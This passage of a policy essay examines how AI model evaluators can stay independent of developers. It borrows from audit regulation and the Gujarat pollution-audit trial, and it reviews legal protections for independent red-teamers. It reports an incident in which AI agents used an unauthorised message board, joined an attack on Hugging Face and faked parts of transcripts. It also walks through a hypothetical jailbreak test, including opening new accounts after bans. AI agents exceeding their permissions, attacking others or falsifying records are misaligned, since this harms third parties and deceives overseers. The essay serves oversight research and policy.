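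OpenAI's protocols for assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off rule should cover the assessing firm as well as its staff, so that the developer can't buy the firm until, say, two years after the firm's last report.

### Who pays evaluators, and who lets them in

METR's policy is to take no payment for assessments like the one at OpenAI. It accepts free credits for running the developer's models, and it used about $400,000 worth in those six days. That would be nearly 7% of the hypothetical evaluator's annual budget. An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on the developer for an expensive resource.

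The developer also controls forms of access that evaluators may not be able to buy. At METR's request, OpenAI raised the team's query limit for its model from 40 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute to 400 million. It also switched off filters that had been interfering with the analysis. If OpenAI had done neither, the team would have got through far less material, and hardly anyone would have called it retaliation.

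Transluce isn't taking payment for its placement either, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Nonprofits that work on these terms have to pay salaries with money from elsewhere, mainly donors. This removes the developer's direct control over salaries, but donors may have their own ties to developers, including shares in them, so an evaluator should name its donors.

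Other evaluators accept fees. The marketing firm Stan Ventures summarises OpenAI's 2025 terms as offering assessors funding or subsidised computing, with neither tied to the results. Such a rule stops a developer from paying for a particular answer, but the developer can still withhold the next contract over unwelcome findings.

Redwood Research is less exposed to retaliation by developers than most evaluators. Buck Shlegeris, who runs it, writes that being shut out by developers would be "a bummer" but wouldn't threaten the group's existence, because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with them. An evaluator with other worthwhile work can continue if a developer withdraws access.

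Government institutes stand to lose only access, not income. In August 2024 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given both the American and British institutes early access to o3. But *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists CAISI, METR and Apollo among evaluators that lack the time and model access for rigorous testing.

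It should be clearer whether a developer may withdraw this access. The 2024 announcement did not mention withdrawal. Since the arrangements are voluntary, a developer can presumably decline to offer its next model, whatever it has promised about the current one. It would then lose the institute's expertise and might annoy the government. Officials who want firmer access should get written agreement on the grounds for withdrawal, a notice period, and the right to announce that a developer has withdrawn.

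An institute that loses early access can still test a model after release, as any customer can. But it could not warn anyone before the launch or test models that the developer uses only internally.

### What publishing would cost the hypothetical evaluator

The hypothetical evaluator gets $3.6 million of its $6 million budget from one developer. Suppose its director puts the chance of losing that contract at 5% in a normal year, and at 30% if the evaluator publishes the finding. The expected loss from publishing is the increase in risk multiplied by the value of the contract:

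(0.30 − 0.05) × $3.6 million = $0.9 million a year

At an average cost of $300,000 per employee, that is equivalent to three jobs. But the evaluator will lose either twelve jobs or none, and an organisation that loses twelve of its twenty staff may not survive, so the expected loss understates the director's problem. The 30% is a guess. If the true figure were 15%, the expected loss would be $0.36 million, and at 50% it would be $1.62 million.

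The table keeps the 25-point increase in risk and changes the way the evaluator gets its money.

| Arrangement | Income at risk per year | Expected loss from publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Annual contract with one developer | $3.6 million | $0.9 million a year |
| No developer provides more than 15% of the budget | $0.9 million | $0.225 million a year |
| Pooled fund with five equal contributors | $0.72 million | $0.18 million a year |
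| Contract with two years' notice | Nothing for two years, then $3.6 million | Nothing for two years, then $0.9 million a year |
| Legal right of access, with other funders replacing half the lost income | $1.8 million | $0.45 million a year |
| Legal right of access, with funding from a compulsory levy | Nothing | Nothing |

**A smaller share from each developer.** The 15% limit would work well in theory, but the evaluator would have to raise the other $2.7 million elsewhere. Also, if one developer drops an evaluator over a harsh report, others may decide that the evaluator is too risky to let in. In its footnote, METR expressed a version of this worry about how developers in general would respond.

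Several developers would pay into a pooled fund, and an independent board would choose the evaluators. If one of five equal contributors withdrew, the evaluator would lose $0.72 million of its $3.6 million, unless the others made up the difference. This protection depends on the board making the choice, because if each developer can still pick its own evaluator from the pool, the whole $3.6 million is at risk again.

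A guaranteed two years' notice gives the evaluator time to find other income before any cut takes effect. It reduces the expected loss over the five years after publication from $4.5 million to $2.7 million. A notice period is better than a fixed three-year contract, because a fixed contract would give the evaluator almost no protection after a finding in its last months.

A less demanding option is to settle the next contract before the current test produces results. Transluce's six-week placement, for example, starts in early December. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not yet decided the details, so OpenAI may know what Transluce has found when it decides how much access to give next time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with reports at least every quarter. That would also help, because the developer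 would have to interrupt work in progress to get rid of an evaluator, and readers would notice a missing report.

**A legal right of access** doesn't by itself replace lost fees. If no other funder came forward, the expected loss would still be $0.9 million. But donors and governments have more reason to replace the fees if the developer can't respond by locking the evaluator out. The figure of one half in the table is an assumption, not an estimate. With a compulsory levy, the evaluator's income would no longer depend on the developer's opinion of the report. Whoever distributes the levy could then pressure the evaluator instead, and the surveys of policy evaluators show that public bodies also pressure the people they commission.

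Income and access need separate protection, because a pooled fund could keep the hypothetical evaluator's twenty staff employed while the developer gave them nothing useful to test. An evaluator negotiating now, without legislation to help, should ask for a notice period that covers both income and access.

### Can an evaluator be independent if it needs an invitation?

Some critics would say that better contracts can't make an evaluator independent if it has access only by invitation, because it will still avoid offending whoever invited it. They would add that its presence may reassure the public and so reduce the pressure on governments to write binding rules. METR's footnote supports the first argument.

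Refusing access, however, would leave the public knowing less. Because METR accepted those six days, the public has an outside account of how about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and how some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR also found that the agents had faked parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. It reached these findings without seeing OpenAI's own report on the incident. Had METR refused, it could only have commented on whatever OpenAI chose to publish.

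This reply is more convincing for facts than for reassuring verdicts. The number of agents that joined the attack is useful to readers regardless of METR's relationship with OpenAI. Readers need to trust the evaluator much more to accept a conclusion that the risk is low when it is based on evidence the public can't see. Evaluators who depend on goodwill should therefore be more cautious about reassuring the public than about reporting what they found.

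Evaluators could also discourage developers from withholding access by giving a poor rating to any that do. Buck Shlegeris explains that assuming the worst makes ratings less accurate and lets developers dismiss them as uninformed, but if evaluators make their best guess instead, a developer with unusually bad practices gains by hiding them. For example, when AI Lab Watch, a project that rates developers, marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little, some staff at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible. Evaluators could address the problem by publishing their best estimate of the risk and, separately, a list of what the developer refused to show.

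Apollo Research argues that outside assessment of training works only if it becomes the norm, rather than an arrangement with one cooperative developer. If every major developer hosted evaluators, a developer that sent them away would stand out, and the evaluators could work elsewhere.

Until then, evaluators have to decide which terms are too poor to accept. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such work "may not amount to much" without enough access and resources. Apollo later said that OpenAI's terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, but it went ahead with the pilot anyway. That is defensible as long as Apollo can describe the limits publicly and is prepared to leave, or to publish "we could not tell", if the access proves too narrow to support a conclusion.

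## What the rules protecting auditors achieve

Apollo and the other evaluators negotiate their protections separately in each agreement. Financial auditors, who check a company's accounts on behalf of investors, face similar pressure from clients, but in the United States the law protects them. Congress wrote most of the current rules into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved years of misleading accounts.

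Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001, Andersen staff met to discuss the client. According to a 2002 story that Fox News (2015) reposted, they talked about the conflicts of interest of Enron's finance chief, who was also earning money from a partnership that did business with Enron. They estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and judged the risks manageable, and Andersen kept the client.

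It is harder to show that the money influenced anyone's judgment. The magazine CFO reported that Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, dismissed the idea on television. He had a point, because Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, whereas the hypothetical AI evaluator gets 60% of its budget from one developer. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston partners who ran the account. Carl Bass, an in-house accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. In March 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped him from advising on the Enron audit.

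The people doing the work can face more pressure from a client than their firm's overall dependence on that client suggests. A big consultancy such as Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, could easily meet the 15% limit on income from any one developer and still have a team whose jobs depend on that developer.

A jury convicted Arthur Andersen in 2002 over the destruction of Enron documents, and the firm gave up its licences to audit. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but the damage to Andersen's reputation kept it from returning as a viable business, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*. That left four large accounting firms, so big companies now have little choice of auditor.

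### Six rules and the pressure each one blocks

Before 2002, a company's managers often chose, paid and dismissed the auditors who checked their accounts. Sarbanes-Oxley gave these powers at listed companies to the **audit committee**, a group of directors who can't be managers or take consulting fees from the company. A finance chief who resents an auditor's objection now has to persuade the committee to dismiss the auditor or cut its pay. The committee is still part of the company, though, and managers can complain to it that the auditor is slow or expensive.

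The Act also **bans auditors from selling their audit clients most other services**, including bookkeeping, financial software design, valuations and internal auditing. The audit committee has to approve any that remain, such as tax advice. The ban stops a company from punishing its auditor by giving the next consulting contract to another firm, which hardly anyone would notice, whereas dismissing the auditor attracts attention.

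Under **partner rotation**, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over after five years, although their firm can stay. This limits how long one person's career can depend on keeping one client happy. A related rule on job offers bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if certain of the company's senior officers worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year.

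Inspection gives auditors a reason to resist their clients, because an inspector may later read the file of any audit in which they gave in. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Sarbanes-Oxley created, reviews samples of audits at the largest firms every year and at smaller ones at least every three years. A compulsory levy, mainly on listed companies, funds the board.

The six largest firms did better in their latest inspections, according to *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026). The improvement could reflect better audits or more lenient inspections. Comparisons over time may soon get harder because the PCAOB's chair plans to overhaul the inspection programme (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The PCAOB has also proposed dropping a requirement for the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate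 their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

Fewer companies may also need an auditor to vouch for their internal financial controls. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt many more of them. Protections that depend on a regulator can disappear when the regulator no longer wants to keep them.

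**The rule against improper influence**, Rule 13b2-2, comes closest to a ban on retaliation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, explained it in *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003). Company officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, may not coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence an auditor. The SEC's examples of conduct that could break the rule include:

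- offering the auditor a future job or a contract for other work;
- cancelling the audit, or threatening to, because the auditor objects to the accounts;
- trying to have a partner removed for objecting, as Enron did with Bass;
- blackmail and physical threats.

The SEC added that undue time pressure, late information and staff who are never available could also qualify. The rule applies even if the auditor doesn't give in, and it covers negotiations over hiring the auditor as well as the audit. It can also apply to lawyers, customers and the auditor's own colleagues if they pressure the auditor under an officer's direction.

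But the rule protects the accounts more than the auditor. It applies only if the person pressuring the auditor knew, or should have known, that the pressure could make the accounts misleading in a way that would matter to investors. A company that publishes accurate accounts and then drops its auditor out of spite may not break the rule. The SEC also accepted that companies often have legitimate reasons to replace an auditor.

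The rule doesn't cover internal auditors, who work for the company itself. Some commenters on the draft wanted them included, but the SEC replied that the rule's purpose was to protect independent audits. Sarbanes-Oxley has a separate provision for employees who report fraud. Under *15 USC 7242*, only the SEC can enforce the rule in civil proceedings, so an auditor who loses a client can't use it to sue for the lost fees.

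**Disclosure of departures** deals with the silent dismissal. When an auditor leaves, a listed company must file a public notice under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K within four business days. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* says there are no exceptions, even just before the annual report. As Perkins Coie (2023) explains, Item 304 of Regulation S-K sets out what the notice has to cover:

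- whether the auditor resigned or declined reappointment, or the company dismissed it;
- whether its reports in the past two years were adverse or qualified, meaning that it rejected the accounts or approved them with reservations;
- whether the audit committee or the board recommended or approved the change;
- whether the company and the auditor had disagreements.

A disagreement counts if it was about accounting principles, the company's disclosures or the scope of the audit, and might have affected the auditor's report. According to SEC guidance (2008), the company must also ask the departing auditor for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with the company's account. The company must file the letter with the notice or disclose that the auditor refused to write one. It then repeats the disclosure to shareholders for at least two years. The company can still dismiss the auditor, but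 the auditor gets a chance to contradict it in public.

### A randomised trial in Gujarat

Researchers have difficulty measuring how much these rules improve audits because Congress changed several of them at about the same time for all listed companies, leaving no comparable companies under the old rules. Under the new rules, the client still hires and pays the auditor. The best causal evidence on changing that arrangement comes from a trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

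Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire a private firm each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Audit teams already needed recertification every two years, the regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. An audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

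The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, 233 of them, chosen at random, came under a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
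3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers checked samples of plants under both systems.

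| Final audit season | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit: auditors' share minus engineers' share | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' false figures tended to fall just under the limit, where they would look less suspicious than very low figures would. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

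Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. If the same people behave differently when someone else chooses and pays them, an evaluator's integrity may matter less than an organisation's critics and admirers assume.

The plants also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants also faced the greatest threat of punishment, since the regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off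 electricity, for extreme violations.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new system got all of them. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. A client that still chooses its auditor can pick a lenient one, even if the auditor is paid from a central pool. Random assignment leaves room for bribes if nobody checks the auditors' work, and if checks are the only change, auditors still have a reason to be known as lenient.

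Two comparisons give weak evidence about the effects of the separate parts. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other plants, after allowing for trends. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after an engineer had recently checked their work there. But neither comparison was randomised, so something else could explain the results. The trial also lasted only two years, and auditors and engineers might have learned to collude in a longer one.

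### Do companies shop for a better opinion?

A company that expects bad news from its auditor might look for a more lenient one, a practice known as opinion shopping. *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching* (Chow and Rice, 1982) found that American companies were more likely to change auditors after a qualified opinion, but that those that switched were no more likely to get a clean opinion the next year.

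Comparing the opinions received by companies that switch auditors with those received by companies that stay can miss successful opinion shopping, because companies that switch are often in worse financial shape. Suppose 100 struggling companies each have a 60% chance of a bad opinion from their old auditor and a 45% chance from a new one. If they all switch, about 45 get bad opinions instead of about 60, but that is still a higher rate than among healthy companies that stayed. Companies can also shop by staying with an auditor they know to be lenient.

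Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, estimated what audit opinions British companies would have received if they had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors. He found that unfavourable opinions would have been more common, which suggests that opinion-shopping worked. This is weaker evidence than a trial because it depends on how well a statistical model predicts opinions that no auditor gave.

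Duflo and colleagues cite a similar comparison from credit ratings. Strobl and Xia examined two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid for one agency's ratings, and investors paid for the other's. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

### Did rotation and the ban on side business help?

The evidence for partner rotation is mixed. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that auditors of Chinese companies corrected the accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. This suggests that partners are more careful when a successor is about to see their work, and that the successor takes a fresh look at the accounts. But *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021), which used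 American inspection data, found no decline in audit quality as partners stayed longer, and little benefit from replacing them.

Some reformers wanted to rotate whole firms. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of this, but Congress left it out of Sarbanes-Oxley. Gujarat's three-year limit did rotate firms, but its audits were still unreliable. The limit may have helped, but it wasn't enough while each plant could choose the next firm.

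Studies of auditors selling other services to the companies they audit mostly use data from before Congress banned some of those services. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between an auditor's fees for other services and its willingness to warn that a client might fail. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examined whether such fees were linked to companies later having to correct their accounts. It found no consistent link for fees from financial software design or internal auditing, both covered by the ban, but did find one for fees from a miscellaneous group of other services.

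These null results suggest that banning side business achieves little if the client still controls the main contract. They don't show that money has no influence, because the fees weren't assigned at random. American auditors also risk lawsuits and their reputations, which may keep them honest despite a conflict of interest.

The evidence for inspection is somewhat better. Some foreign governments used to stop the PCAOB from inspecting auditors on their territory, even when the auditors' clients sold shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in a client's controls. Countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result fits the Gujarat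 trial, in which checking auditors' work was one of several changes.

### What AI evaluation could borrow

Sarbanes-Oxley regulates an industry with many trained auditors, detailed accounting standards and clients that must have an audit. AI evaluation has few qualified evaluators and no settled standards, and developers usually have no legal duty to let anyone test their models. Some of the law's rules would therefore suit AI evaluation better than others.

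A developer could immediately give a board committee the job of hiring its assessors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which already hears disputes with Transluce, could choose the assessors and decide whether to renew their agreements. The team planning a launch would then have less power over the people testing the model. But the incentives are weaker than in accounting, where directors who tolerate false accounts hurt the shareholders they represent. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the developer, so a committee that serves shareholders may be too willing to accept the risk. The committee should therefore include members with a duty to the public.

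Evaluators could also accept a ban on side business like the one for auditors, though the evidence for it is thin. They would not be allowed to sell safeguards, software or advice to a developer while testing its models. This would be expensive for small organisations, which have few other developers to sell to. They could also lose expertise, since some of the people best able to test a model's internal workings learned how by helping developers. An evaluator that can't afford a complete ban should at least disclose the work and keep it smaller than the evaluation contract.

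**Rotation** is probably the worst fit. If only two organisations can run a serious biological evaluation, rotation would pass the work back and forth between them. Each new team would also have to learn the developer's systems again, and METR's six days at OpenAI showed how little time evaluators can have. Duflo and colleagues note that financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, and suggest assignments longer than a year. Rotating the person who leads an embedded team every few years, while keeping the same organisation, would make more sense. A fixed schedule would also help because a developer that asked for an early change would have to explain why.

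**Public inspection and repeat tests** would need an inspector with access to models, which could be a government institute or a second evaluator. The inspector would repeat a random sample of the first evaluator's tests on the same version of the model, much as the engineers repeated pollution readings. Suppose the hypothetical evaluator ran 40 biology tasks and softened the results of ten. If the inspector repeated eight at random, it would have a 92% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If the evaluator had softened only two, the chance would fall to 36%, so the sample should always include important tasks.

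A different result wouldn't prove dishonesty, because a model's score, unlike a dust reading taken by a standard method, can change with the instructions, the tools and the skill of the tester. The inspector would need the full record of the first test to tell weak testing from a softened result. AEF-1 is a start on common standards, but it covers evaluators' independence and access more than how to run a particular biology test, so two competent teams could still disagree about what counts as a fair attempt.

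A rule against improper influence could borrow much of the SEC's wording. The best parts of that wording cover failed attempts, pressure during contract negotiations and pressure through third parties. The rule would need a new test for harm, because "materially misleading" accounts have no exact equivalent in capability evaluations. That harm could be a misleading statement about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A developer could avoid making such a statement by rewriting its own threshold first, so the rule should apply to the threshold in force when testing began.

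A rule protecting evaluators should also fill the gaps that the SEC left. It should cover internal staff, because they run many of the tests and excluding them would make even less sense than it does in accounting. It should forbid punishing evaluators after an accurate report, even if the punishment could not change what the public reads. Evaluators should be able to enforce the rule themselves, because no regulator yet oversees these contracts as the SEC oversees auditors.

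**Disclosure of departures** is the easiest rule to copy. It doesn't require an agreed standard for tests or many evaluators, and developers could promise it by contract now. Under a version of Item 4.01, the developer in the hypothetical case would have four business days to announce that the agreement had lapsed and to disclose any disagreement from the past two years over methods, scope or conclusions. The evaluator could attach a letter saying that the biological finding had caused a dispute about the launch.

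An AI version of the rule should explicitly cover lapsed contracts and large cuts in access. The evaluator would still be only as frank in its letter as it could safely be. But over time, the notices would show how often contracts end after unwelcome findings.

**The whole Gujarat package** would protect evaluators better than any of these rules alone, but it is the hardest to copy. The trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, while only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model in depth. Ties to competitors shorten the list further. Anthropic backs Goodfire, for example, so anyone assigning Goodfire to test an OpenAI model would have to consider whether that backing matters. Random choice can still work with a short list, because even two candidates are enough to stop the developer from picking the lenient one.

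Paying evaluators for accuracy would also be risky until someone can establish the right answer, because they might copy the result they expected the inspector to get. A flat fee from a pool, with repeat tests, would avoid this. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down, so an honest report on an AI model may have much less effect if nobody can delay the launch.

The most important difference is that Gujarat's plants couldn't refuse the auditor they were assigned, while a developer with no legal duty to accept testing can reject an evaluator by declining the test. Until such a duty exists, developers would have to agree to a randomly chosen evaluator before they know who it is, with a public notice if they later back out.

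## Protecting researchers who test without a contract

Independent red-teamers don't need a developer to select them, but they must agree to its customer terms. Developers write these terms to stop misuse, but the terms also restrict honest testing. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that leading companies' terms prohibit independent research into most sensitive flaws. The terms also let companies sue researchers, or close their accounts without explanation or appeal.

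Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check whether the companies had good reasons. The exception is Reid Southen, an artist and one of Longpre's co-authors, who tested whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted work and finished the project despite being banned. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Midjourney banned Southen after he first reported his results, then banned two more accounts that he opened to finish the project. It also kept the subscription fees and added a warning about legal action to its terms.

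### One test, step by step

Suppose a university virologist wants to know whether a public chatbot would help a novice grow a dangerous virus.

1. **Opening an account.** The virologist accepts terms that forbid asking for help with biological weapons. The planned test would break this contract.
2. **Asking the questions.** The virologist sends 200 questions, many of them jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. The developer's filters may suspend the account, which the laboratory may also need for other work. The developer could sue for breach of its terms. It could also claim that the virologist exceeded authorised access to its computers, or bypassed a technical lock on copyrighted software.
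3. **Automating the test.** A script sends questions until it reaches the service's limit on requests, then waits and tries again. This adds little legal risk, but it makes the account more conspicuous.
4. **Returning after a ban.** The developer closes the account at question 120, and the virologist opens another with a different payment card. This is legally the most dangerous step, because the virologist now knows that the developer has withdrawn permission.
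5. **Reporting the result.** The developer may reply that its reporting programme covers only security bugs. Any legal promise attached to the programme may then not apply.
6. **Publishing.** The developer may close the new account or threaten to sue.

Losing the account is the most likely of these harms and can be enough to stop the work. Longpre and colleagues also describe researchers choosing milder attacks to avoid trouble, or sharing sensitive results only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do safety research, so it leaves out anyone who had already given up on it.

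### Computer-access law and copyright

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, allows criminal charges and civil suits over accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access allowed. It is not at all clear that a clever prompt counts as either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people entitled to obtain information don't exceed their authorised access merely because they obtain it for a forbidden purpose. That ruling should help the virologist in step 2, but less so after the ban.

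*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022) sets out federal prosecutors' policy of not charging good-faith researchers. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. They must also try to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety.

The policy has two weaknesses for AI evaluators. It restrains only prosecutors, so companies may still bring civil suits against researchers, as Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) pointed out. The definition is also about security, and a chatbot that coaches a novice through growing a virus may be working exactly as its software allows, so a prosecutor could doubt that this is a "security flaw". Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity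 Research* questioned how much the policy would change prosecutors' behaviour.

Copyright law is a smaller threat than many researchers feared. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. Researchers asked for one covering work on the trustworthiness of AI systems, and in October 2024 the office recommended refusing it. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted the office's recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

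The reason for the refusal helps researchers more than the refusal hurts them. The Copyright Office concluded that most of the techniques they had described probably don't break section 1201 in the first place:

- Opening a new account after a ban uses valid credentials, so it doesn't bypass the login system.
- Waiting and retrying complies with a request limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it.
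- A jailbreak prompt goes through the same system as any other prompt. It doesn't switch off a lock.

Hacking the login system itself could still break the law. The Copyright Office added that an exemption might do harm by implying that researchers without one were acting illegally. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said that the decision was not a comment on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the reasoning.

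This protection is incomplete because a court could disagree. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these requests, already disagreed on one point. It thought using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would be circumvention.

The U.S. Copyright Office blamed the researchers' difficulties on developers' control of their own platforms, which no copyright exemption would change. It also noted that nobody had named a project abandoned because of section 1201. Researchers who drop a test on legal advice should keep a record of it to supply that missing evidence. The petition period for the next set of exemptions, which will run from October 2027 to October 2030, closed on 24 August 2026. The office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives 7 December 2026 as the deadline for supporting evidence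 on the ten classes under consideration.

### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

Because the law leaves developers in control, Longpre and colleagues asked them to adopt a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. They split the promise into two commitments, one against lawsuits and one against bans, because a researcher who is protected from lawsuits can still lose their account.

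Under the **legal safe harbor**, a developer promises not to threaten or sue a researcher who follows its disclosure rules. The developer treats the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up claims under section 1201, and waives any terms that forbid the test. The safe harbor would remove most of the civil risk in the virologist's test, but it can't prevent a criminal charge and it binds only the developer.

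The **technical safe harbor** protects researchers' access. The developer promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and not to restrict research because it goes against the company's interests. It offers an appeal to anyone it suspends and restores accounts it closed wrongly. It also runs an access programme in which independent reviewers consider research proposals.

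In return, researchers report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data, avoid disrupting the service, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. That period makes sense for a working jailbreak, but a safe harbor should let researchers publish their conclusions, without those details, sooner, as the publication clause for contracted evaluators does.

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere and found few protections for researchers who test without a contract. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed signs of having an appeals process. Existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole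 discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A promise on those terms protects a researcher little after an embarrassing finding, because the company that wants to punish the researcher also decides whether the promise applies.

OpenAI read an early draft of the paper and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This suggests a developer can fix the problem quickly if it wants to. But the wording was ambiguous, and "academic" may exclude people like Southen.

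### Which promises cover safety findings

Progress since then has been slow. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Of the promises in the 2024 review, OpenAI's covered some safety research, while Anthropic's and Meta's covered only security research.

Developers have channels for receiving reports, but having a channel does not commit a developer to protecting the researchers who use it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including four run by developers, and consulted 49 experts in the summer of 2025.

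| Developer's channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports? | Route to public disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents | No | No |

The virologist's finding doesn't fit well anywhere in this table. Safety engineers would call it a hazard, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and none of the four channels lists hazards as such. It is not a software vulnerability in the usual sense, nor is it clearly an incident, because no one has come to harm, although the model's answers may have violated OpenAI's policies. Google's programme defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three, and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. OpenAI's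 content form is probably the closest match, but it is the only one of the four without a route to public disclosure.

Many researchers didn't know that these channels existed. Those who found a flaw affecting several companies' models often had to report it to each company separately. FLARE-AI, the tool that came out of the study, is meant to fix this. It accepts reports of hazards as well as vulnerabilities and incidents, and researchers can use one form to report to several developers and public databases. They can also download the report and send it themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in the tool's development.

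FLARE-AI allows anonymous reports, but a developer can still identify a researcher whose report quotes the prompts used in testing. The developer can search its records for those prompts and find the account that sent them, which has a name and a payment card attached.

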